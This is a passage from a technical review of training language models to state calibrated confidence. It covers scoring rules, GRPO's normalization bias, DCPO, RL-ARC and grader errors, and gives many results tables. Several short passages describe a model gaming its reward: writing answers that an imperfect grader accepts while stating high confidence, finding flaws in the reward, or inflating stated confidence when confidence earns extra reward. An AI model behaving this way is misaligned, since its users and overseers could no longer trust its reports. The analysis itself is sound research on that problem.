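p · [S(q, 1) − μ₁] / σ₁ + (1 − p) · [S(q, 0) − μ₀] / σ₀,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the outcome is yes, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same figures for no. If the forecasts are mostly above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. As the forecasts rise, the imbalance grows and pushes them higher still.

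The formula also shows where this ends. Suppose the forecasts lie close together around some value, with a standard deviation of s. A forecast slightly above the others, by an amount d, then changes the reward by d times the slope of the scoring rule. But σ₁ and σ₀ are s times the size of those same slopes, so the slopes cancel and the expected advantage is about

p · d/s − (1 − p) · d/s = (2p − 1) · d/s.

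This is positive whenever p is above one half, regardless of the current forecast. The same factor, 2p − 1, made the reward −|q − a| improper. Dividing by the spread pushes forecasts to the same extremes under any smooth strictly proper rule, including the Brier and log scores.

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect with log score rewards. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own random probability that the answer was yes, and a minimal model that chose one of 99 forecasts for each category. With standard GRPO, the model learned to forecast 99% in every category where yes was more likely than no, and 1% in the rest. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

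They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell.

| Training algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy, which here counts a forecast as correct if it is on the right side of 50%, barely changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The first two rows differ only in the division, which is strong evidence that the division caused the problem. Bereket and Leskovec also calculated the advantages under the Brier score and found the same bias, but did not train a model with it.

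Unlike forecasts, graded answers each have their own outcome within a group. When a group includes both right and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards, so differences in confidence have little effect after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When all the answers are right, only the confidences differ, and the division magnifies those differences. With a success probability of 0.9, all eight answers are right 43% of the time. We therefore expect standard GRPO to push confidence too high on easy questions and, by the same reasoning, too low on hard ones. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR drove confidence towards extreme values, though they did not test whether the division was responsible.

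Turtel and colleagues dropped the division so that the size of each update would depend on the scoring rule and not on which forecasts were in the group. They also dropped the KL penalty, which is commonly added to keep the model close to its original behaviour. With this penalty, the model gives up some expected score to stay close to that behaviour, which may be badly calibrated. A small penalty may do little harm in practice, since Bereket and Leskovec kept one in their gene experiment and still got an ECE below 0.04.

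### When a direct loss can replace the reward

A developer who knows the right answer does not always need reinforcement learning to train a model to give probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes models that choose from a list of options without writing any text, for example to decide which office should handle a letter from a court. The model gives each option j a probability wⱼ, which serves as its confidence in that option. Let cⱼ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

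One way to train this model is to sample an option and reward it with cⱼ − wⱼ, its correctness minus its own probability. If the options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the possible rewards are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for this kind of training, changes the model's parameters in proportion to the reward times the gradient of the logarithm of the sampled option's probability. (The gradient is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises a quantity fastest.) Averaged over the samples, the update is

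Σ wⱼ (cⱼ − wⱼ) ∇ ln wⱼ = Σ (cⱼ − wⱼ) ∇wⱼ = −½ ∇ Σ (wⱼ − cⱼ)².

The first step uses the identity w∇ln w = ∇w, and the second uses the rule for differentiating a square. The sum on the right is the Brier score over all the options, so on average this reward moves the model in the direction that lowers its Brier score, at half the rate of gradient descent on the score itself. A binary reward has no −wⱼ term, so it would keep pushing probability towards whichever option is most often right.

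The identity holds only because the same probability determines both the reward and how often the model samples the option. If the model could write its confidence separately, its expected reward would be p − q, so it would do best by always writing 0%.

Antunes and colleagues train directly on the scoring rules when they know the correct option, because this leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is still necessary when the developer sees only the result of the chosen option. For example, sending a letter to one office reveals whether that office was right, but not which other office would have been. Written reasoning also requires reinforcement learning, because a program's check of a sampled answer has no gradient. CREDO therefore uses reinforcement learning for the text and a direct loss for the confidence.

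### Separate credit for the answer and the confidence

When a developer uses RLCR with ordinary GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 30% earns 0.51, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 80% earns −0.64. If these two responses are in the same group, training reinforces the 30% confidence and discourages the 80% confidence, even though 80% is accurate. These errors cancel over many responses, because most answers with 80% confidence are right and earn 0.96, but they make learning slower and less stable.

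Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident, the updates for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions. Confident responses are more often correct, so training for accuracy makes them more common and raises the model's average confidence, but calibration requires lowering that average.

However, the proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to reduce calibration error. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 90% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 85%, 35 points above its accuracy. If training turns a tenth of all its responses from wrong to right, accuracy rises to 60% and average confidence only to 86%, so the gap narrows to 26 points. Replacing wrong answers with right ones can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. So the proof does not show that more accuracy means worse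 calibration, but noisy credit may still be a good reason to separate accuracy from calibration.

Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), calculates two advantages for each response. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get one based only on correctness, and the tokens of the confidence get one based only on the confidence reward. Giving up on a question therefore earns the answer tokens nothing, however accurate the low confidence is. The confidence reward is

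−|q − T|, with T = b · m + (1 − b) · a,

where m is the share of correct answers in the group, a is the grade of this answer, and b is a weight between 0 and 1. Including m makes the target less noisy than a single grade of 1 or 0.

In Ma and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% on the five mathematics tests and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. The model trained with binary rewards had an average accuracy of 60.4%, or 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. RLCR's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower than that of the binary-reward model when both had to give an answer and a confidence.

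A more serious problem is that DCPO's confidence reward, based on the distance |q − T|, is not proper. Ma and colleagues prove that a separately trained confidence will match the model's accuracy, but their proof assumes a strictly proper rule. The expected distance is smallest when the model reports the median of the target, which can be far from its average. For example, if b = 0.5, the group is large, and every answer has a success probability of 0.7, the target is 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. Stating 85% gives an average distance of 0.15, while stating the true 70% gives 0.21. At a success probability of 0.3, the best report is 15%. The reward therefore favours confidences that are too extreme.

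With b = 1, the bias disappears in a large group, but every answer to a question has the same target, so training doesn't reward the model for giving its better answers more confidence. When Ma and colleagues used only the group's share as the target, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209.

Fan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with all three methods, using three runs for each.

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, programming | ECE, programming |
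|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR but clearly worse calibrated. In mathematics, it was no better calibrated than the model trained with binary rewards. This fits the objection to DCPO's reward, although the two methods also assign credit differently. Fan and colleagues were comparing both with their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour either.

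A developer can keep separate credit and replace the distance with its square. CREDO does this with the same kind of mixed target. The best report is then the average of the target, which still differs from the success probability if some answers to a question are better than others. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time, but one line of reasoning leads to an answer with a 90% chance of being right. With groups of eight and equal weights, the best report for that answer is

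0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.5 = 0.725.

The answer's own grade counts for slightly more than half, because it is also part of the group's share. Confidences are right on average for each question, but too low for good answers and too high for poor ones. Using only the answer's own grade removes this bias but makes the target noisier. In a single run of each version, Fan and colleagues got the best accuracy and Brier score with equal weights, and a lower ECE in programming with the answer's own grade alone.

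### What the grader measures

The success probability p is the probability that the grader marks an answer correct, so it differs from the probability that the answer is correct whenever the grader makes mistakes.

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being true. The grader accepts 10% of false answers and rejects 5% of true ones. The success probability is then

p = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355,

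and under any strictly proper rule the model does best by stating 35.5%. A user who wants to know whether the answer is true would be better served by 30%.

More generally, if h is the chance that the answer is true, the best report is 0.10 + 0.85h, which ranges from 10% for an answer that is certainly false to 95% for one that is certainly true. With these error rates, the reported confidence is too high when h is below two thirds and too low when h is above that. If the error rates were the same for every answer, a developer could measure them on a sample that people had checked, then correct each confidence by subtracting 0.10 and dividing by 0.85. Calibration tests that use the same grader would not reveal the problem, because the model would be perfectly calibrated to that grader's grades.

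Real graders make more mistakes on some answers than on others. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accept a TriviaQA answer if its F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is above 0.5. If the reference is "University of Cambridge", then "University of Oxford" shares two of three words and passes with a score of 0.67. If the reference is "Paris", then "He was born in Paris" scores only 0.33 and fails, though it is true. A model could learn to adjust its confidence for these patterns. When the reward also trains the answers, as in RLCR, the model could learn to write answers that pass more easily and to state high confidence in them.

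A grader can also return a probability instead of a verdict. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested such a grader, which their company had built. It judges a solution without seeing the reference answer, and they calibrated it on 1,024 labelled responses from other models. They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B's answers, but not a stated confidence. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when they trained with the reference answers. But when they trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the grader gave solutions an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% were correct.

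That error matters more for training confidence than for training answers. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a grader that rates all of them 0.11 too high still reinforces the right ones. But a model that learned its confidence from the grader's probabilities would be 11 percentage points too confident on average, and it would be overconfident on the hard problems, where users most need a warning.

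## Judging the trained model, and what the experiments found

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones right. If it states 60% confidence every time, all its answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is zero. A second model gives the same answers but states 100% confidence on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. It is overconfident on both, since its accuracy is 90% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones.

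| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Answers shown at a threshold of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | None |
| 100% on easy questions, 50% on hard ones | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.81 | 50, of which 45 are right |

ECE ranks the first model higher, although its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score ranks the second model higher because it depends on both calibration and discrimination. If we group answers by stated confidence q, and A is the accuracy within a group, then

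Brier score = average of (q − A)² + average of A(1 − A).

The first term measures miscalibration, and is 0 for the first model and 0.025 for the second. The second term gets smaller as a model sorts its answers into groups that are mostly right or mostly wrong, and is 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

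The formula also gives a baseline for the Brier score. A model that always states its average accuracy, A, scores A(1 − A), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 10%. If such a model's accuracy fell from 30% to 10%, its Brier score could therefore improve from 0.21 to 0.09 without the model getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports results from training a 7-billion-parameter agent with four variants of a Brier reward. Training reduced the agent's ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and its Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so always stating 5.7% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.054. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to the agent learning this average. AUROC early in each task rose by 0.05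 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only correct formatting, which is better evidence that the agent learned to distinguish successful attempts from failures.

### Checks to run together

Each measure misses some failures, so an evaluator needs several of them.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at each level of difficulty | The model gives up on hard questions |
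| Abstention rate | Accuracy looks high because the model answers only easy questions |
| ECE | Confidence is generally too high or too low |
| AUROC | Confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Brier score, compared with A(1 − A) | Confidence is no better than a constant |
| All of these on unfamiliar subjects | The model learned how hard its training questions were, and little else |
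| Total confidence in rival answers | The model contradicts itself |

Accuracy has to be on the list because a badly designed reward can produce a perfect Brier score and no correct answers.

To run the last check, an evaluator asks the same question many times, averages the confidence that accompanies each distinct answer, and adds up the averages. If a model sometimes answers that a bridge opened in 1887, with 70% confidence, and sometimes 1889, with 60%, the total is 130%. Only one of the dates can be right, so at least one of the confidences is too high. (A small excess may be harmless, because different lines of reasoning can turn up different evidence.)

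It also helps to have one figure that measures how useful the answers and confidences are together. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) scores a system at different confidence thresholds, much like the quizzes used earlier to build the RLCR reward. Averaged over all thresholds and doubled, this score equals the RLCR reward, which for a whole test is accuracy minus the Brier score.

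### The main RLCR experiments

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. They trained copies with the binary reward and with RLCR, first on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and then on 15,000 problems from Big-Math. They kept only math problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost without error, and left out those that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more than 70% of the time. They sampled 32 responses to each question and removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

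The experiments compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence from the binary-reward model. The simplest was to ask the model for one. Another was to train a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier that reads the question, reasoning and answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. One classifier was trained with the log score and another with the Brier score. An alternative that takes less compute, a linear probe, calculates the estimate from a weighted sum of the numbers in the answering model's final layer.

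The table shows results for the models trained on HotpotQA. The test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present. The last four columns are averages over six other datasets: TriviaQA and SimpleQA (facts), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), GPQA (expert-level science), and MATH-500 and GSM8K (mathematics).

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
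|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary, log-score classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Binary, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Binary, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
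| Binary, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. The 0.9-point difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 3 points either way for each model on 1,000 questions.

However, the binary-reward model is easy to beat on calibration, because it was never trained to state a confidence. During testing, the researchers added an unfinished sentence about confidence to the end of its response and had it fill in the number, which was nearly always close to 100. A model that always states 100% has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate, and 0.37 is this model's error rate. The comparison shows that RLCR taught the model something useful, but it does not show that the binary reward destroyed an existing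 ability, since the untrained model was also badly overconfident.

A harder test is to compare RLCR with always stating 62% confidence. That would give a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 could have come from learning the average. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that RLCR taught the model more than the average, because constant confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5.

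Practice at stating confidence doesn't explain the AUROC either. Damani and colleagues took the binary-reward model and used the Brier reward to train only its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence, much as *Rewarding Doubt* trains only the confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, about the same as for a constant confidence. They suggest that the binary-reward model may have been a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may support each other.

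### Unfamiliar subjects

On the six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the binary-reward model. This is a large improvement, but an average error of 21 percentage points is still substantial.

RLCR's calibration errors on individual datasets seem to come from confidence that varies too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 12% on SimpleQA and 91% on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.34 and 0.30. Its Brier scores are consistent with overconfidence throughout SimpleQA and underconfidence throughout CommonsenseQA. If so, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79.

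RLCR's average Brier score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 56% confidence, its average accuracy over the six datasets. It is worse than the 0.17 it would get by stating its actual accuracy on each dataset for every question in that dataset.

A less informative model sometimes has a better ECE. On CommonsenseQA, the binary-reward model had an ECE of 0.09 against RLCR's 0.30, because it gave every answer high confidence and happened to be right 91% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, while RLCR's was 0.73. The classifier trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.42 on CommonsenseQA, so its success on SimpleQA may also have been accidental.

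RLCR was also 2.3 points more accurate than the binary-reward model on these datasets. Almost all of this gain came from MATH-500 and GSM8K, and the two models were about equally accurate on the other four.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The binary-reward model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", wrote in its analysis that he was not a well-known figure in oceanography, and gave 25% confidence. Both answers are wrong. Even 25% is high for an answer with so little support, but a reader would at least know to check it.

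Damani and colleagues also added up the confidences in rival answers to the same question. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets, they often exceeded 100%, though by less than the binary-reward model's. The RLCR model can therefore still give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

Even so, the confidences were good enough to improve the answers. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and counted each as a vote weighted by its confidence. Averaged over the seven datasets, this was more accurate than a majority vote or choosing the most confident answer. Having the model reassess the same answer several times and averaging the confidences improved the Brier score only slightly, because the model's confidence in a given answer did not vary much.

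### What the written analysis adds

RLCR rewards accurate confidence and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and the binary-reward model to write one.

| Method | Tokens per response, HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
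| RLCR, with analysis | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Binary reward, with analysis | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Binary reward, without analysis | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR was still much better calibrated than the binary-reward model was with one, and its responses were less than half as long as usual. But the researchers changed the instructions only during testing. Writing analyses during training may have taught the RLCR model to judge its answers even without them, so the table doesn't show how well the reward would work if the model were trained without analyses.

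They also tested whether the analysis is useful without the stated confidence. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict correctness, using either the binary-reward model's responses or RLCR responses with the stated confidence removed. The RLCR responses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but made little difference to one with 7 billion. The largest classifier could apparently detect a doubtful answer from the reasoning alone, while the smaller ones needed the analysis.

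### A separate classifier as the main rival

Training a separate classifier is the strongest alternative to RLCR. It doesn't change the answering model, so a badly designed confidence reward cannot reduce that model's accuracy. On HotpotQA, the classifier trained with the log score nearly matched RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.21.

On mathematics, the classifiers discriminated better than RLCR. The next table covers the models trained on Big-Math. The first columns of results are averages over Big-Math, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and the last four cover five datasets on other subjects. RLCR's own analyses of mathematics problems were vague, so for the version in the last row, the researchers first trained the model to imitate about 500 analyses written by DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model.

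| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects | Brier, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Binary, log-score classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
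| Binary, Brier classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Binary, linear probe | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 52.5% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Binary, token probability | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| RLCR after imitation | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

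RLCR and both classifiers have an ECE of 0.10 here, but the classifiers have an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR only 0.67. The imitation stage closed this gap, so the vague analyses probably contributed to RLCR's lower AUROC.

Imitation lowered accuracy outside mathematics to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when they added a line to the prompt telling the model not to write arbitrary numbers when a question had nothing to do with mathematics, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit rather than lost knowledge. But the added line also weakened the calibration advantage, raising ECE from 0.18 to 0.21 and lowering AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62.

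Accuracy minus the Brier score, the measure of overall usefulness described above, gives a more even picture of the rivals.

| Training data and test | Binary reward | Log-score classifier | Brier classifier | RLCR | RLCR after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | – |
| HotpotQA, other datasets | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.35 | – |
| Mathematics, same subject | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
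| Mathematics, other subjects | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

RLCR's advantage was clearest on unfamiliar datasets after training on HotpotQA. After training on mathematics, the Brier classifier did slightly better than RLCR even on other subjects, because the binary-reward model gave more accurate answers. RLCR's confidence transferred better than the classifiers' in both experiments, but its answers and confidence taken together were clearly better only after training on HotpotQA.

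The classifier is as large as the answering model, so the developer has to train and run two 7-billion-parameter models. However, the developer can add the classifier to a model that is already in use and run it after the answer is complete. RLCR requires a new training run but then needs only one model, which writes about 150 extra tokens per HotpotQA response.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

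Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to improve RLCR by having the model state two confidences: q for its answer and r for its reasoning. Their rewards are

correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)² − 0.4(q − r)²
wrong answer: −q² − 0.15r².

The first part of each line is the RLCR reward. The extra terms penalize a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They are meant to discourage a model that noticed a weak step from being very confident in its answer, even if the answer turns out to be right. But no part of the reward checks whether the reasoning is sound, so r is a confidence in the reasoning only because the prompt describes it that way.

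The new terms also make the reward slightly improper. For an answer with a success probability of 0.5, the best r is about 0.73q, and substituting this gives an expected reward of

q − 1.055q²,

which is highest at q = 0.474. The model therefore does best by stating 47% for its answer and 34% for its reasoning. With a success probability of 0.7, the best answer confidence is about 67%. The bias is always towards lower confidence and never exceeds about 3 points.

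Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math and tested them on six mathematics datasets and six others. They also trained the same models with RLCR, so their results are an independent test of it.

| Model and method | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 56.9% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
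| Qwen2.5-7B, binary with separate estimator | 56.9% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 47.6% | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary with separate estimator | 66.6% | 0.83 | 0.20 | 47.2% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
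| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, binary | 59.5% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.80 | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

RLCR again improved calibration for every model, in mathematics and other subjects. It was less successful at preserving accuracy. The Llama model, which its developers had already trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, was 7.4 percentage points less accurate in mathematics with RLCR than with the binary reward. A separate confidence estimator discriminated better than RLCR in mathematics but not in other subjects, as Damani and colleagues also found.

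RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The accuracy gains are hard to judge because three of the six mathematics datasets have only 30 or 40 problems. If each dataset counts equally, three more correct answers on a 30-problem set raise the average by 1.7 points, which is the whole difference between RL-ARC and RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the weights of the extra terms changed accuracy by up to 3.5 points.

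A control experiment by Lee and Lee shows that the lower ECE proves little. For Qwen2.5-7B, they randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidences among the questions and recalculated the scores.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | Brier, mathematics | Brier, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC, shuffled | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

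Lee and Lee emphasize that shuffling made RL-ARC worse, so its confidences contained some information about individual answers. But the shuffled confidences still had a lower ECE than RLCR's, and their Brier scores were as good or better. On average, shuffling raises the Brier score by twice the covariance between confidence and correctness, a measure of how closely they vary together. The increase was only 0.01 or 0.02, so this connection was weak. For this model, then, much of RL-ARC's advantage came from a better overall range of confidence values, and little from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

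Tests of each extra term on its own support the same conclusion. With only the penalty on wrong answers, ECE on other subjects was 0.15. With only the penalty on gaps, it was 0.21, about the same as RLCR. In theory, the model could avoid the penalty on wrong answers by always setting r to zero, without changing q. Its answer confidence improved anyway, perhaps because the model tends to write similar numbers for r and q, so lowering one lowers the other.

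The evidence is better for Qwen3-8B, where RL-ARC raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.76 to 0.83. This matched the separate estimator's AUROC, and RL-ARC did not need a second model.

### Replications and failures

Damani and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA experiment with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 and left accuracy almost unchanged. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell less, from 0.36 to 0.23. Both models had an AUROC of 0.58, so their confidence did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. OLMo's Brier score of 0.24 was about what a model would get by giving every answer the same confidence, and Qwen3's score of 0.28 was worse. Qwen3 did better on unfamiliar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.17.

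In Tan and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Big-Math, RLCR produced good calibration and the binary reward produced the most overconfidence. The binary-reward model also had to state a confidence throughout training, so its overconfidence can't be due to a lack of practice at this. This answers one of the objections to the original comparison.

The comparisons by Ma and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues in the last section had more mixed results. RLCR slightly reduced accuracy in both, and in Fan and colleagues' tests it improved calibration much more in programming than in mathematics.

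A related reward also helped models that look up documents before answering. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a penalty shaped like the Brier score with a reward for abstaining. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept the training data and settings the same, precision and truthfulness fell on average for both models they tested.

The clearest failure was with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train it on TriviaQA with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, which lasted 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. ECE moved between 0.12 and 0.22, but only because accuracy changed from one group of questions to the next.

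A weak incentive may explain why the confidence hardly moved. If a model is right 76% of the time, lowering its confidence from 92% to 76% raises its expected reward by only 0.16², or about 0.026. At 92% confidence, the rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 1.84. This variation obscures the small gain from lowering confidence, and few responses state a lower number, so GRPO gets little signal to reduce it. The researchers say they tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure shows that RLCR can be hard to get working but doesn't establish that it cannot work on a model of this size.

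They had more success without reinforcement learning. Starting from the same model, they used a probe to estimate correctness from its internal activations, then trained the model to write those estimates as its confidence. The model's ECE on the training task fell to 0.031. This method combines the advantages of a separate classifier and RLCR, since the result is a single model that states its own confidence.

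Another option is to reward a model for its performance across many questions. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for using varied confidences and for coverage, the share of questions a model can answer within a given tolerance for error. It also keeps a Brier reward for each answer, but reports that removing this reward had "little or even positive impact". Scoring each confidence separately may be unnecessary if other parts of the reward already encourage discrimination.

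### Larger models and commercial use

The models in these experiments had between about 2 and 14 billion parameters, and most had 7 or 8 billion. They are far less capable than the leading commercial models, so the results may not carry over to those models. A stronger model may be better at recognizing its own mistakes, which would make the reward more effective, but it may also be better at finding flaws in the reward or the grader.

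No frontier developer appears to have disclosed that it trains a released model's stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. Developers publish few details of their rewards, so some may do this without saying so. Outsiders can test whether a commercial model's stated confidence is accurate, but they can't tell from the result which reward produced it. GPT-5-mini often abstains on SimpleQA, which suggests that something in its training discouraged guessing, but that could have been a penalty for wrong answers, examples of people declining to answer, or human ratings.

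## When stated confidence has stakes beyond its score

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only if the model gains nothing else from the number it states. Suppose a developer trains a model with the Brier reward but also pays it s times its stated confidence q, perhaps unintentionally, because the people who rate its answers like a confident tone. For an answer with success probability p, the expected reward is

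−(q − p)² + sq,

leaving out the term −p(1 − p), which does not depend on q. The slope of this expression is −2(q − p) + s, which is zero at

q = p + s/2.

With p = 0.7 and s = 0.2, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 80% confidence, even though its answer is right only 70% of the time. Compared with stating an honest 70%, this worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01 but adds 0.02 in extra reward.

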